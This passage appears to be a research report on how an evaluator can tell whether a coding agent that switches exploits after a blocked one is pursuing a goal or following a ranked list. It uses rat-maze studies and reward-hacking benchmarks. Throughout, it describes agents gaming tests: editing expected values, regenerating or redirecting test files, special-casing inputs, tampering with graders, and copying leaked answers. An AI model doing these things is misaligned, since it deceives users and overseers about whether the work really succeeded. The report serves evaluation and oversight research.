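An agent might likewise first choose between cheating and honest work, and only then choose how to cheat. If hard-coding were no longer available and the agent made both choices again, it would still cheat 40% of the time, or in 16 of the forty runs instead of ten. If it stuck with its original decision to cheat after the failure, it would cheat again in all forty.

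So trying another exploit does not refute a list. The list predicts the order of the remaining exploits more firmly. In each of these versions, editing the tests stays twice as common as overriding the checker and six times as common as looking up the answer. If 20 of the 28 had looked up the answer, which only 2% of fresh runs do, that would be evidence against the list, and a judge would want to know what about the failure led the agent to do it.

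The judge can still learn something from a second exploit about what kind of run this is. In the invented example, 27% of fresh runs are exploit-only. That share rises to 67% among runs that hard-coded, and to 95% among those that then cheated again. A user would certainly want to know that a run had never considered doing the job properly, but that was already true before anything failed.

### What agents do when exploits are unavailable

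Few figures exist on what real agents try after an exploit fails. The evidence is better on what they do when the exploits aren't there to begin with. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Every job had an honest solution, but the environments also had weaknesses found in many ordinary test set-ups, such as a grading script or a file of precomputed answers that the agent could reach. Automatic rules searched the log of commands and file accesses for six types of exploit.

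Thaman compared these environments with hardened ones, which combined four defences. The agent could reach fewer files, intermediate outputs varied between instances, the environment verified that the agent had done each step, and the grader ran where the agent could not tamper with it. Hardening cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

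Honest work may have been the next option in line, which agents took once the exploits were gone. One of Thaman's examples fits this reading. An agent running OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It listed the directory, found a metadata file that already contained the answers, and copied them in two calls. In the version without that file, the same agent did the job honestly.

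But the hardening was in place from the start of each run, so the figures cover all fresh runs in an environment with fewer exploits, including the great majority in which the agent would not have cheated anyway. They don't show what agents chose after trying an exploit and seeing it fail. In the invented example, this would be like removing hard-coding and starting 150 new runs. We would learn little about the 30 earlier runs in which the agent had already committed to hard-coding.

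The steady success rate is also weaker evidence of honesty than it appears. Thaman scored success by recomputing the answers out of the agent's reach, and scored exploits separately. The o3 run that copied its answers counted as a success. An agent that makes up its results will usually fail the recomputation, so the agent could fail in both environments without changing the success rate.

The results for each defence on its own are more helpful, because each defence closes some exploits and leaves others open. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 4.1% with reduced file access, 5.2% with randomized outputs, 4.4% with verification of steps and 3.8% with a protected grader. These reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but the four defences together lowered the rate by only 5.7 points, so their effects evidently overlap. It looks unlikely that agents regularly replaced a closed exploit with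 an open one, because each defence would then have achieved little alone and the combination would have achieved much more than the sum. Some replacement could still be hidden in these totals, because a run counts once however many exploits it contains.

### Repeating an exploit that worked

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, looked at what agents do after an exploit. They planted exploits in text-based games so that a program could detect each use. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, guessing a secret five-letter word in each, and kept their memory of earlier games. A file somewhere in the filesystem contained the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played twenty such series. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

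The three models often played several games before they found and used the file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again in later games, and Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive". But the experiment contained only one exploit. The agents were repeating a method that had worked, so the result doesn't show what they would have tried next if it had failed. Hull would have expected the repetition, as would almost anyone else, because success strengthens a habit and makes it the first one tried the next time.

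Comparing runs that have cheated with runs in general brings back the problem of the forty runs. Suppose someone pools equal numbers of runs from two DeepSeek models in Thaman's benchmark, V3, which exploited in 0.6% of runs, and R1-Zero, which did so in 13.9%. The overall rate is about 7%. But R1-Zero accounts for 96% of the runs that cheat, so if each of those runs had a second, independent opportunity, about 13% would cheat again. The rate would nearly double even though cheating once did not make any run more likely to cheat again. This selection effect can't explain a rise to near certainty like the one in the Wordle series. The obvious explanation for that rise is that an agent remembers where it found the answer.

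Roth and colleagues conclude more modestly that the repetition shows the exploits were deliberate. This seems right, because an agent that opens the same hidden file in game after game is not doing so by accident. But an agent can also deliberately take the next item on a list, so even clear proof of intent doesn't settle which of the two explanations is correct.

### Recovering the ranking by resampling

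For a particular incident, a judge can estimate the ranking directly by resampling. The judge restores the saved transcript and files to a point shortly before the first exploit, lets the model continue, records the first candidate it tries and stops the run. After many repeats, each candidate's share is the fraction of runs in which the model tried it first. The judge then removes the first exploit and scales up the other shares by Luce's rule, which gives the ranked-list prediction for the second attempt. To test the prediction, the judge can restore the transcript to just after the failure, resample from there and compare the new shares with the predicted ones.

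Resampling from a single transcript largely removes the problem of runs differing from the start. Given the same transcript, including any hidden reasoning, a language model assigns the same probabilities to what comes next. If the original run leaned towards exploits from its opening sentences, every resampled run starts with the same tendency. Researchers can't do this with rats, which is one reason the dispute about animals lasted so long.

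A good restart point is usually after the agent has looked through the files and before it has announced what it will do. If the restart is too early, the resampled runs have time to diverge, and those that lean towards exploits are again mixed with those that don't. If it is too late, the agent has just written that it will update the expected values, nearly every run does so, and the ranking has only one entry.

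The agent needs to have explored its environment first, because it can't rank an exploit it doesn't know about. Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was to find the file containing the Wordle solution. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and in none when they had to find it themselves. A ranking taken at the start of the transcript could therefore omit an exploit that the agent would rank highly ten steps later.

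An agent's ranking can change with the difficulty of the work and from one stage of a run to another, so a ranking from an easier task is no substitute either. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the jobs, with the same exploits available but more honest work to do. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on these, against 12 on the standard versions. All thirteen models cheated more often on the harder versions, with o3 going from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard jobs, did so in 1.8% of runs, though a rise that small in a single model could be chance. When Thaman chained jobs together, the exploit rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first at which agents could not check their own results.

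The number of runs matters most for the candidates at the bottom of the list. An exploit with a true share of 2% has a 45% chance of not appearing in forty runs. In two hundred runs it would appear about four times, but four appearances are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. A judge who wants to say that the second exploit was nowhere on the list needs several hundred runs, which quickly becomes expensive when the tasks are long.

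Once the judge has a ranking, it limits how strongly a single second exploit can support the goal explanation. If the list gives the second exploit a probability of 60%, the observation can favour the goal explanation by at most 1 to 0.6, or about 1.7 times, because the goal explanation can't give it a probability above 100%. If the list gives it 2.5%, as Luce's rule did for looking up the answer, the limit is 40 times. The goal explanation will seldom reach the limit, because a replanning agent also has several routes to choose from. The calculation shows which incidents are worth arguing about. If special-casing was the shipping agent's most likely alternative, choosing it as the second exploit is at most weak evidence against a list.

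If the shares after the failure don't match the prediction, the simple list explanation is wrong, but this doesn't yet show that the goal explanation is right. The error message may have changed the model's probabilities, or the agent might re-score its whole list after every step.

### Exploits named before the failure

The judge can sometimes answer the question from the transcript, without any reruns. If the shipping agent wrote, before it touched the file, that it could either update the expected values or return them directly for the six parcels, then it was already considering special-casing and didn't think of it because of the lock. The judge needs to find where the agent first mentions the second exploit as something it might do, and check whether that came before the first exploit failed. An earlier mention of the same file for some other purpose isn't enough.

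Roth and colleagues print a trace in which two exploits appear together like this. The model was playing a hard version of Wordle with only two guesses. While reading the game's source code, it noticed that the program pads a short guess with letters from the secret word, and it wrote that it would exploit this. It then decided to check the filesystem for hints as well, and opened a file that appeared to hold the answer before trying a short guess. If it had tried the short guess first and the trick had failed, an observer who saw only its actions would have thought it went looking for a new exploit in response, even though it had both in mind from the beginning.

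In another trace from Roth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered the same padding trick and rejected it because it broke the rules of the game. It went back to ordinary guessing but also began investigating where the game stored the secret word. The agent moved from one exploit towards another although nothing had failed. Roth and colleagues selected these traces as illustrations, so the traces don't show how common this behaviour is.

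If the agent named the second exploit early, that is good evidence that it was in line, unless the agent named it as a fallback for a possible obstacle. For example, the agent may have written that if the file turns out to be locked, it will put the values in the function instead. A judge should therefore read how the agent introduced the second exploit. A bare list of options supports the ranked-list explanation, while a fallback chosen to suit a particular obstacle is closer to what the traveller did at the closed bridge.

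Silence about a second exploit is much weaker evidence, because an agent that can carry out an exploit without mentioning it can also have one in reserve without mentioning it. Among models that showed their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the runs that contained an exploit. In the other 28%, the agent cheated without explaining itself. The judge can still look at what the agent did early on. If the agent opened the checker's source code before its first exploit, it had at least seen what it needed to override the checker.

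If neither the reasoning nor the early actions settle the matter, the judge can return to the resampled runs and read what the agent wrote in them before anything failed. If special-casing comes up as an option in 70 of 200 such runs, its absence from the original run is very weak evidence that the agent hadn't considered it. If it never comes up before the lock but regularly comes up after it, the agent probably thought of it because of the lock.

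## Checking whether the agent skipped a route that was bound to fail

Once a judge knows the order in which an agent would have tried its candidates, a sharper test is to look at failures that rule out the next candidate as well as the one that failed. An agent working down a fixed list will still try the next candidate and fail for the same reason, while an agent that uses the reason will skip it, just as the traveller who finds the bridge collapsed drops every road that crosses it. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik, psychologists at the University of California, ran a test of this kind on rats in a 1930 paper called *"Insight" in Rats*.

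### Three paths and a block

The rats learned to run to a single goal box by three paths of different lengths. The short and middle paths joined before the goal and shared the last stretch, while the long path reached the goal separately. According to *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006), the rats took the middle path when the experimenters blocked the short one before the junction. When the block was on the shared stretch, they went directly to the long path, the only one still open.

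A fixed order would send the rat to the middle path in both cases, and so would the simplest version of Hull's hierarchy of habits. A rat that knows the layout will take the middle path in one case and the long path in the other. The two cases look much alike to the rat, which runs down the short path, meets a barrier and comes back to a choice point where both remaining entrances are open. The experiment needs both positions of the block because, if rats preferred the long path after any frustration, the far block alone would have made them look insightful.

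The direction of the effect is more certain than its strength. Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*, describe a preference for the long path, not a universal choice. They also report a critical 1991 review in which F. Ciancia found that later diagrams of the maze were incomplete or wrong, that the numerical data, including the number of trials, were loosely reported, and that the method had serious flaws. But Dove and Thompson repeated the experiment in 1943 with the worst of those flaws corrected and got the same result, as did Caldwell and Jones in 1954 with a modified maze.

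### Arguments over insight

Tolman and Honzik concluded that they had "definitely proved" insight. Dewsbury (2000), in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*, notes that Hsiao, one of Tolman's students, had already reported evidence of it in 1929. He adds that several researchers, including Keller and Hill in 1936, soon questioned whether the idea was necessary. Harsh and Kuo revisited the subject in 1937, in the same university series as the original paper. Kuo, another of Tolman's students, called his paper *Forced movement or insight?* and dismissed terms such as "insight" and "reasoning" as "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis". His criticism is fair, because calling the rat's choice insight doesn't explain how the rat made it. A more useful question is which simpler processes would also make a rat skip the middle path.

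Dove and Thompson suggested that a rat retreating from the block might have mistaken the entrance of the middle path for its exit and avoided it. The rats had bumped into a closed door at the exit during preliminary training, and the two ends looked alike because both met the short path at a right angle. Caldwell and Jones tested this by building a maze in which the entrance and exit looked very different. The rats still chose the long path, so confusion between the two ends can't be the whole explanation.

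Bouchekioua and colleagues propose another process, called sensory preconditioning. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone followed by a light, and later sees the light followed by a shock, it will react to the tone with fear even though the tone was never paired with a shock. In the maze, the rat learns during training to associate the entrance of the middle path with the shared stretch. When it meets the block, it learns to associate the shared stretch with an obstruction. Back at the choice point, the entrance reminds the rat of the shared stretch, which reminds it of the obstruction, so it turns away without comparing routes.

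This explanation doesn't require insight, but it still requires the rat to have learned that the middle path leads to the shared stretch, which a fixed order of habits doesn't include. So the experiment counts against a fixed order whether or not the rat had insight, but it doesn't show how the rat uses its knowledge of the layout.

An experiment Tolman published in 1932 shows that such knowledge can easily go unused. Rats learned to reach food by going through a white curtain rather than a black one. The experimenter then put them directly into the food box and gave them an electric shock. Back at the start of the maze, they ran through the white curtain to the food box as before. In another phase, the rats received the shock at the end of a normal run. They hesitated on the next run, received a second shock, and then all refused to leave the start. Tolman accepted that conditioning explained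 these results better than his own theory did. A judge should therefore be wary of assuming that an agent that skips a doomed route in one project will do so in the next.

An animal can also look purposeful when it can't find a good detour. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes an experiment in which Winocur and colleagues damaged the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for spatial memory, in rats that had learned their way around an environment two weeks earlier. After the experimenters placed a barrier, intact rats readily switched to the next best route. The operated rats often failed to, and some of their errors lasted for days, even though they moved clearly and purposefully towards the goal. Similarly, a coding agent's confident manner after a failure is poor evidence of how it chose its next step.

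### The same test with a locked file

Suppose the shipping project has a command that regenerates the expected values by running the function on each parcel and saving the results. Developers use such commands to update the tests after changing a function on purpose. The agent now has three exploits. It can edit the six figures directly, regenerate the whole file, or special-case the six parcels. The lock blocks both the direct edit and regeneration, because both write to the same file. Regeneration therefore corresponds to the rat's middle path, and special-casing to its long one.

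The judge first resamples 200 runs from just before the agent touched the file. In this invented example, 100 runs edit the figures, 64 regenerate the file, 16 special-case the parcels and 20 keep repairing the function. If the agent follows a fixed ranking, regeneration should still be four times as common as special-casing after the direct edit fails. The skip rate, which is the share of special-casing among runs that try either of these two exploits next, should then be about 20%. If the agent takes account of the lock, the skip rate should be much higher, say 70%.

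A fixed ranking may predict a skip rate below 20%, because editing the file and regenerating it are near-duplicates, like Debreu's buses of different colours. An agent that decided to change the expected values before choosing how would turn to regeneration more often after the edit failed. If all 164 runs that changed the file went to regeneration, the skip rate would be 16 out of 180, or about 9%. Using 20% therefore favours the fixed-ranking explanation.

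Ten or twenty runs are enough to tell a skip rate of 20% from one of 70%. Suppose the judge restarts the agent just after the lock, collects ten runs that try one of the two exploits, and decides against the list if five or more choose special-casing. An agent with a true skip rate of 20% would reach five about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 70% would fall short about 5% of the time. With twenty runs and a threshold of nine, both error rates drop to about 1% or less. Runs that go back to honest work don't count, so if half of them do that, the judge has to start about forty to get twenty. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, with some two hundred needed to tell 20% from 30% at error rates of about 5%.

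Without reruns, the judge has only the choice the agent made in the original incident. If a replanning agent would special-case 70% of the time and a list-following agent 20%, then a choice to special-case multiplies the odds that the agent was replanning by 3.5. This is useful evidence, but it won't convince anyone who began with strong doubts.

A high skip rate needs a control, for the same reason that Tolman and Honzik needed two positions for the block. Any error might make a model give up on test files and turn to the code. To check this, the judge can restore the transcript and replace the tool's reply, using a message that the file is locked in one set of runs and a message that the editing tool has crashed in the other. The crash leaves regeneration available, so an agent that uses the reason for the failure should skip regeneration after the lock message but not after the crash message.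 If 14 of 20 runs special-case after the lock and 4 of 20 after the crash, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in two hundred comparisons.

The wording of the error message can also mislead the judge. Tolman and two colleagues reported in 1946 that rats chose the most direct new corridor to food when their usual corridor was blocked. But a light hung above the food, and the rats could have headed towards it. When Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, gave people an equivalent task in a virtual maze without distinctive cues near the goal, the participants did not choose the most direct corridor. An error message such as "expected values are protected, change the function instead" is a cue like the light, because the agent can follow it without working out what the lock prevents. The message in a rerun should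 state only the reason for the failure.

### What the agent knew about the layout

An agent can skip regeneration only if it knows that the command writes to the locked file. Chapuis, Durup and Thinus-Blanc (1987) showed how much this kind of knowledge matters in *The role of exploratory experience in a shortcut task by golden hamsters*. The hamsters learned two separate runways, each connecting a pair of tables. One group of 26 then made four trips along a new path that linked a table from one pair to a table from the other, while a control group of 20 did not. When all the hamsters were offered a shortcut between the other two tables, 50% of the first group took it, against 15% of the controls. The next day, the figures were 77% and 45%.

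Singer and colleagues had a similar experience with rats, which they trained in a maze with three arms, two of which held food. They later let the rats choose between two new passages at the far end, one leading to an arm that had held food and the other to the arm that never had. When all the arms looked the same, the rats chose the correct passage 49% of the time, no better than chance. A second group learned in a maze whose side arms had different linings, which the rats could not see from where they made their choice. Of these 20 rats, 15 chose correctly on the first test, but the rate over nine tests was only 62%. The researchers had expected some decline, since the rats found food whichever passage they took.

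For the shipping agent, the equivalent of the linking path is the script behind the regeneration command. A judge can compare runs in which the agent read the script before the lock with runs in which it didn't. If the agent skips regeneration only in the runs where it had read the script, it is using what it read. An agent that tries regeneration next without having opened the script may still be a capable planner that lacks one fact.

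An agent that replans might still try the command after reading the script. It could reasonably think that the lock might apply only to its editor and that trying the command is the quickest way to find out. Regeneration takes one command and a few seconds, whereas a rat has to run the length of the middle path to discover that it is closed. So trying the doomed route is weaker evidence against planning than skipping it is evidence for planning, unless the route takes a lot of work. The judge could make the test fairer by using a project in which regeneration takes an hour.

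### A list re-scored after every failure

A more serious difficulty with applying this test to language models is that they generate each action from the whole transcript, which after the failure includes the error message. That message changes the probabilities of all the candidates, so the ranking that the judge measured before the lock may no longer apply. A high skip rate rules out a fixed order, but it is compatible with a list that the model re-scores after every failure. For language models, a re-scored list is the more realistic version of the ranked-list explanation.

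Re-scoring may or may not differ from replanning, depending on what makes the scores change. The message might lower the scores only of commands that contain the file's name. It might lower the scores of anything the model associates with the file, much as the block made the rat avoid the middle path in the account by Bouchekioua and colleagues. Or the scores might change because the model infers which routes the lock stops.

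A fourth exploit helps tell these apart. The agent could copy the file of expected values, change the copy and point the test suite at it. This redirection has to name the locked file but never writes to it, so the lock doesn't stop it. Regeneration writes to the locked file, although the command needn't name it. The table shows how the lock should change the chance of each exploit relative to special-casing, assuming the agent has read the regeneration script.

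| How the agent picks its next exploit | Regeneration | Redirection |
|---|---|---|
| In an order fixed before the failure | Same | Same |
| By avoiding commands that name the locked file | Same | Lower |
| By avoiding anything it associates with the file | Lower | Lower |
| By working out which routes the lock stops | Lower | Same |

If regeneration becomes rarer and redirection doesn't, neither a fixed order nor a general aversion to the file explains the result. But the model may still have learned which commands fail after a permission error, because its training data contains many such errors. To test this, the judge can use an unfamiliar barrier, such as a made-up project rule that the system refuses any change to a listed file unless the change only adds lines. Training data won't show which exploits this rule blocks, so an agent that still skips the blocked exploits must be combining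 the rule with what it knows about each route.

The judge can also see how far ahead the agent looks. In the maze, the entrance to the middle path was open and the block lay well beyond it. The equivalent for a coding agent is a five-step route whose first four steps work and whose last step writes to the locked file. An agent that scores only its next action has no reason to avoid this route until it reaches the last step, whereas an agent that checks the whole route in advance will not start on it. Models that reason in writing can do this check openly, by listing the steps and noticing the problem with the last one.

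An agent that passed all these tests might still be re-scoring a list, but that would no longer be an alternative to the goal explanation. Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, which simulates a rat's brain on tasks including Tolman and Honzik's. They define planning as mentally evaluating alternative sequences of actions to find the best way to a goal, and note that an animal that stores each route separately may be unable to solve a detour problem. Their simulated rat merges its routes into one map of places and the connections between them. A signal spreads backwards from the goal through this map, weakening with each connection it crosses, and the rat takes the direction from which the signal is strongest. If the shared stretch is closed, the signal can reach the choice point only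 along the long path.

The simulated rat scores every direction at each step and takes the highest-scoring one, so in a sense it is re-scoring a list. It is also planning by Martinet and colleagues' definition, because the scores come from a map and a goal. So "re-scoring" and "replanning" can describe the same process. They differ when the scores depend on wording or past associations and not on what each route would lead to.

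### Maps and plans inside a model

Under the goal explanation, the agent also represents the outcome it is working towards, and a skip rate can't show this directly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such representations inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid with walls, written as text, and it had to move one square at a time to a goal square. They trained small networks, called probes, to read the layout of the grid from the model's internal activity.

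The probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. They recovered walls less well. On the decoded map, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but it suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Similarly, a coding agent could try regeneration after the lock because it has misremembered which file the command changes.

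The researchers also tried to predict the model's moves from its activity before it had made any. Using activity from just after the model finished reasoning, the best probe predicted the first move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves was 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning began, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contained some information about a route several steps long, and much more about the next step.

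This makes replanning in a language-model agent more plausible, because the agent appears to have a rough map and the beginnings of a plan. But it doesn't show that the map determines what the agent does. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity to match a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved, its choices changed only if they intervened in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They describe the causal link between the map and the agent's choices as an open question. The agent could also see every wall from the start, so it never had to discover a block by running into it, as Tolman and Honzik's rats did. Arghal and colleagues chose this design partly because language-model agents, including the leading ones they tried, did poorly when they could see only part of a grid and often revisited places they had already been.

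One of their results looks more like association than planning. In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal, and it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the agent no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that this sometimes overrode the goal in its instructions.

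A judge should expect a similar mixture from a coding agent. Its skip rate after a lock may be well above what a fixed list predicts but still below 100%, because in some runs the agent works out what the lock will block and in others it follows a habit learned in training. A rate of 70% therefore doesn't show that the agent was planning during the incident. To establish that, the judge would have to look for evidence of planning in the original transcript, such as a remark that regeneration would hit the same lock.

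### Honest agents skip too

A skip shows that the agent used the reason for the failure, which honest engineers do all the time. After finding the file locked, the shipping agent could have seen that the regeneration command would fail too, and gone back to repairing the function or asked the user whether the six figures were out of date. This would have required the same understanding of the lock as moving on to special-case the parcels. The skip rate excludes these honest runs because it compares only two exploits, but a judge should report how common they are. If 90% of runs return to honest work after the lock, the user has less to worry about than if 10% do, even when the skip rate is 70% in both cases.

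Trying a route that was bound to fail doesn't show that the agent is innocent, either. An agent that tries the direct edit, then regeneration, then special-casing has shown no sign of planning, but it may still have known at every step that the user wanted correct charges.

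## Judging how different the two routes are

A judge who can't rerun the agent has to work from the two exploits, and the most obvious thing to compare is how similar they are. One view is that reaching the same end by two routes shows a goal only if the routes are dissimilar. If an agent edits the expected values and then regenerates them, it may just be stuck on one file, but if it follows the edit by special-casing the six parcels, it seems to be trying to get the suite to pass.

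### The argument from a common cause

Similar acts often share a cause unrelated to their outcome. A man who knocks at the front door of a house and then at the side door may be a salesman who knocks at every door he sees. If he knocks and then telephones the woman inside, he almost certainly wants to reach her, because knocking and telephoning have little in common except that both are ways to reach her.

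In the shipping case, the shared cause might be a cue, such as the name of the expected-values file appearing repeatedly in a test report, or a habit, learned in training, of changing test files. Either would explain a direct edit to the file followed by regenerating it. Neither explains special-casing well, because that leaves the file unchanged. Aiming to make the test suite pass would explain all three exploits.

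Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent's editing tool has crashed and that regeneration and special-casing could both still work. An agent with only a habit of changing test files would regenerate next in 60% of runs and special-case in 5%. An agent aiming at a passing suite would regenerate in 40% and special-case in 30%. Special-casing multiplies the odds that the agent has a goal rather than a habit by 30/5, or 6, while regeneration multiplies them by 40/60, or about 0.67. A judge who began with even odds would put the probability of a goal at 86% after special-casing and 40% after regeneration.

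The arithmetic is right, but it compares the goal with only one narrow rival.

### Lists with very different members

A ranked list could come from something other than a habit of changing test files. The ranked-list explanation doesn't require adjacent actions on the list to be similar, and Hull's habit families already included varied sequences that ended in the same act. In the earlier figures for the shipping project, 100 of the 200 resampled runs did something other than edit the file first, and 16 of those special-cased. A fixed ranking therefore predicts special-casing in 16% of runs after the edit fails. Seeing the agent special-case then multiplies the odds that it has a goal, rather than a fixed ranking, by only 30/16, or about 1.9.

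Real models use different kinds of exploits. In the benchmark by Thaman, o3 mostly tampered with evaluation code or skipped required steps, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly used leaked answers or special-casing. Two exploits from the same model may therefore look different even when the failure of one did not lead the model to try the other.

A defender of the argument can say that if such different exploits share nothing except that they pass the check, the outcome must be what put them on one list. This is a good point, but the outcome may have done so during training. Training that rewards passing tests strengthens any exploit that passes, and the finished model could then try these exploits one after another without representing the outcome at all. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about padding, flattery and made-up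 reasoning, tracing all three to the simplified scores that developers use in training.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) show how reward can have this effect in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a coding model with a test program that had three weaknesses. The model could submit an object that counts as equal to anything, make the program exit early, or interfere through a configuration file. When about 40% of the model's solutions were exploits, they copied it and trained each copy further with two of the three weaknesses repaired, without telling it about the repairs. After 60 more training steps, the copies used the remaining weakness in 49% to 61% of their solutions, and it accounted for 85% to 91% of each copy's exploits.

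The copies came to favour very different exploits because reward strengthened whatever still worked. This shows that a common outcome can shape a model's repertoire before the incident begins. But the change happened over many updates to the model, so it doesn't show what a single run would do after a failure.

If a judge has already estimated the ranking by resampling, dissimilarity adds no evidence against the list explanation, because an exploit's share of the samples, say 16%, is the same whether or not it resembles the previous exploit. Dissimilarity is a rough substitute for that share when nobody can measure the share directly.

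### Distance inside the model

Two exploits may also look very different to a reader but be closely associated in the model. A single forum answer in its training text, for example, may suggest both changing a test's expected output and returning a constant. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for ways to pass tests without doing the task. The models produced 3,632 exploits across 331 tasks, from making up the output to replacing system programs. This shows how wide a range of exploits the models can produce, but not the order in which they would try them unprompted.

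Some evidence from inside models also supports this. Beigi and colleagues trained probes to detect when the model was working out how to exploit a check. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.85 on new examples and still scored 0.81 on a family of exploits left out of their training.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports a test of steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. Vectors made to reduce exploits in coding also greatly reduced them on 400 tasks in ordinary language. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to game coding tests and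 found it 22.5% more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with users who are wrong, although they had not rewarded it for sycophancy.

These findings weaken the inference from unlike exploits to a goal, because one internal state may make many exploits more likely at once. But they don't support the simple habit as an explanation, because a state that makes the model look for whatever a check has missed is closer to the goal explanation than a tendency to edit test files is. The state might also be much vaguer. Steering towards exploits generally made the model less honest, so the exploits may share little more than a readiness to mislead.

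Resampled runs can show how closely a particular model associates two exploits. Suppose that, before anything fails, the model mentions the direct edit as an option in 100 of 200 runs and special-casing in 70. If the two ideas were independent, about 35 runs would mention both. If 60 runs do, the model tends to consider the two exploits together, so a move from one to the other is less remarkable than it looks.

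### The nearest route still open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, described a pattern that reverses the argument. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. They add a penalty for this to its goal, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, so it considers inventing a new one. After further penalties, it plans to build a separate machine to give people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin.

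When a penalty rules out the best option, the next best is often the most similar option that escapes the penalty, because it shares most of the features that made the first one best. So an agent with a goal would take a similar second route.

The page gives three conditions for this pattern. First, the AI must choose actions by their consequences "or is conducting some other search". Second, the domain must be rich enough to contain near-equivalents. Noughts and crosses isn't, because no other square is nearly equivalent to the centre. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Since search alone can meet the first condition, the pattern doesn't require a goal in the demanding sense.

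A defect can also produce the pattern. The page gives the example of a weak chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that move, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same strange reasons. A similar second route could therefore come from either a goal or a bad habit.

This changes the numbers in the first example. If the agent with a goal also stays close to its original route, it might regenerate in 60% of runs and special-case in 10%. Regeneration then doesn't change the odds of goal versus habit, because it is expected in 60% of runs under either explanation, and special-casing only doubles those odds.

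A commenter on the page objected that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximise a goal minus a list of penalties. That is a fair criticism of the design, but the shipping case doesn't depend on the agent having penalties, because a lock closes some routes and leaves others open either way.

How different the second route has to be depends on how much the block closes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 72 simulated sets of regulations and added a written patch each time it found a loophole. Patches written by language models often closed only a shallow version of the loophole and left the underlying mechanism intact. By contrast, the repairs by Beigi and colleagues closed whole families of exploits, so the model had no similar exploit to switch to.

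Liu and colleagues also tested a model that read the growing list of patches but received no further training. It rediscovered 43% of the loopholes that real institutions had later closed. When it saw no patches, it found 54% in the same number of attempts. Reading that earlier routes were closed evidently did not make the model search more widely.

A judge should therefore compare how different the agent's second route is from its first with how different the block required it to be. After the editing tool crashes, regeneration is still available, so an agent that switches to special-casing has passed over a more similar route. The lock blocks regeneration too, so the same switch is less surprising there.

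### Four measures that disagree

This report has not yet defined "similar" exactly. A judge might ask whether two exploits change the same resource, work by the same mechanism, share an intermediate aim, or need the same skill. The table applies these questions to three pairs of exploits from the shipping project. Redirection still means pointing the suite at an altered copy of the file.

| Pair of exploits | Same resource | Same mechanism | Same intermediate aim | Same skill |
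|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit, then regeneration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct edit, then special-casing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct edit, then redirection | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The mechanism is how an exploit makes the suite pass. Direct editing, regeneration and redirection all make the expected figures match the faulty function, while special-casing makes the function match the figures. All four share the intermediate aim of getting six pairs of figures to agree. Overriding the checker would not share that aim, because the suite could then pass while the figures still disagreed. The skill involved in direct editing and special-casing is mostly copying six figures from one place to another. Regeneration requires knowing a project command, and redirection requires knowing how the suite finds its file.

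Every pair of routes is alike on some measures and differs on at least one. Some of these answers depend on finer choices, such as whether to count reading a file as well as changing it. Special-casing doesn't change the file of expected values, but the agent has to read it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses one check for special-cased code and another for edits to test files, and doesn't count reading those files as an exploit. A judge who is worried that both routes respond to the same cue should count reading, because an agent can respond to a file without changing it.

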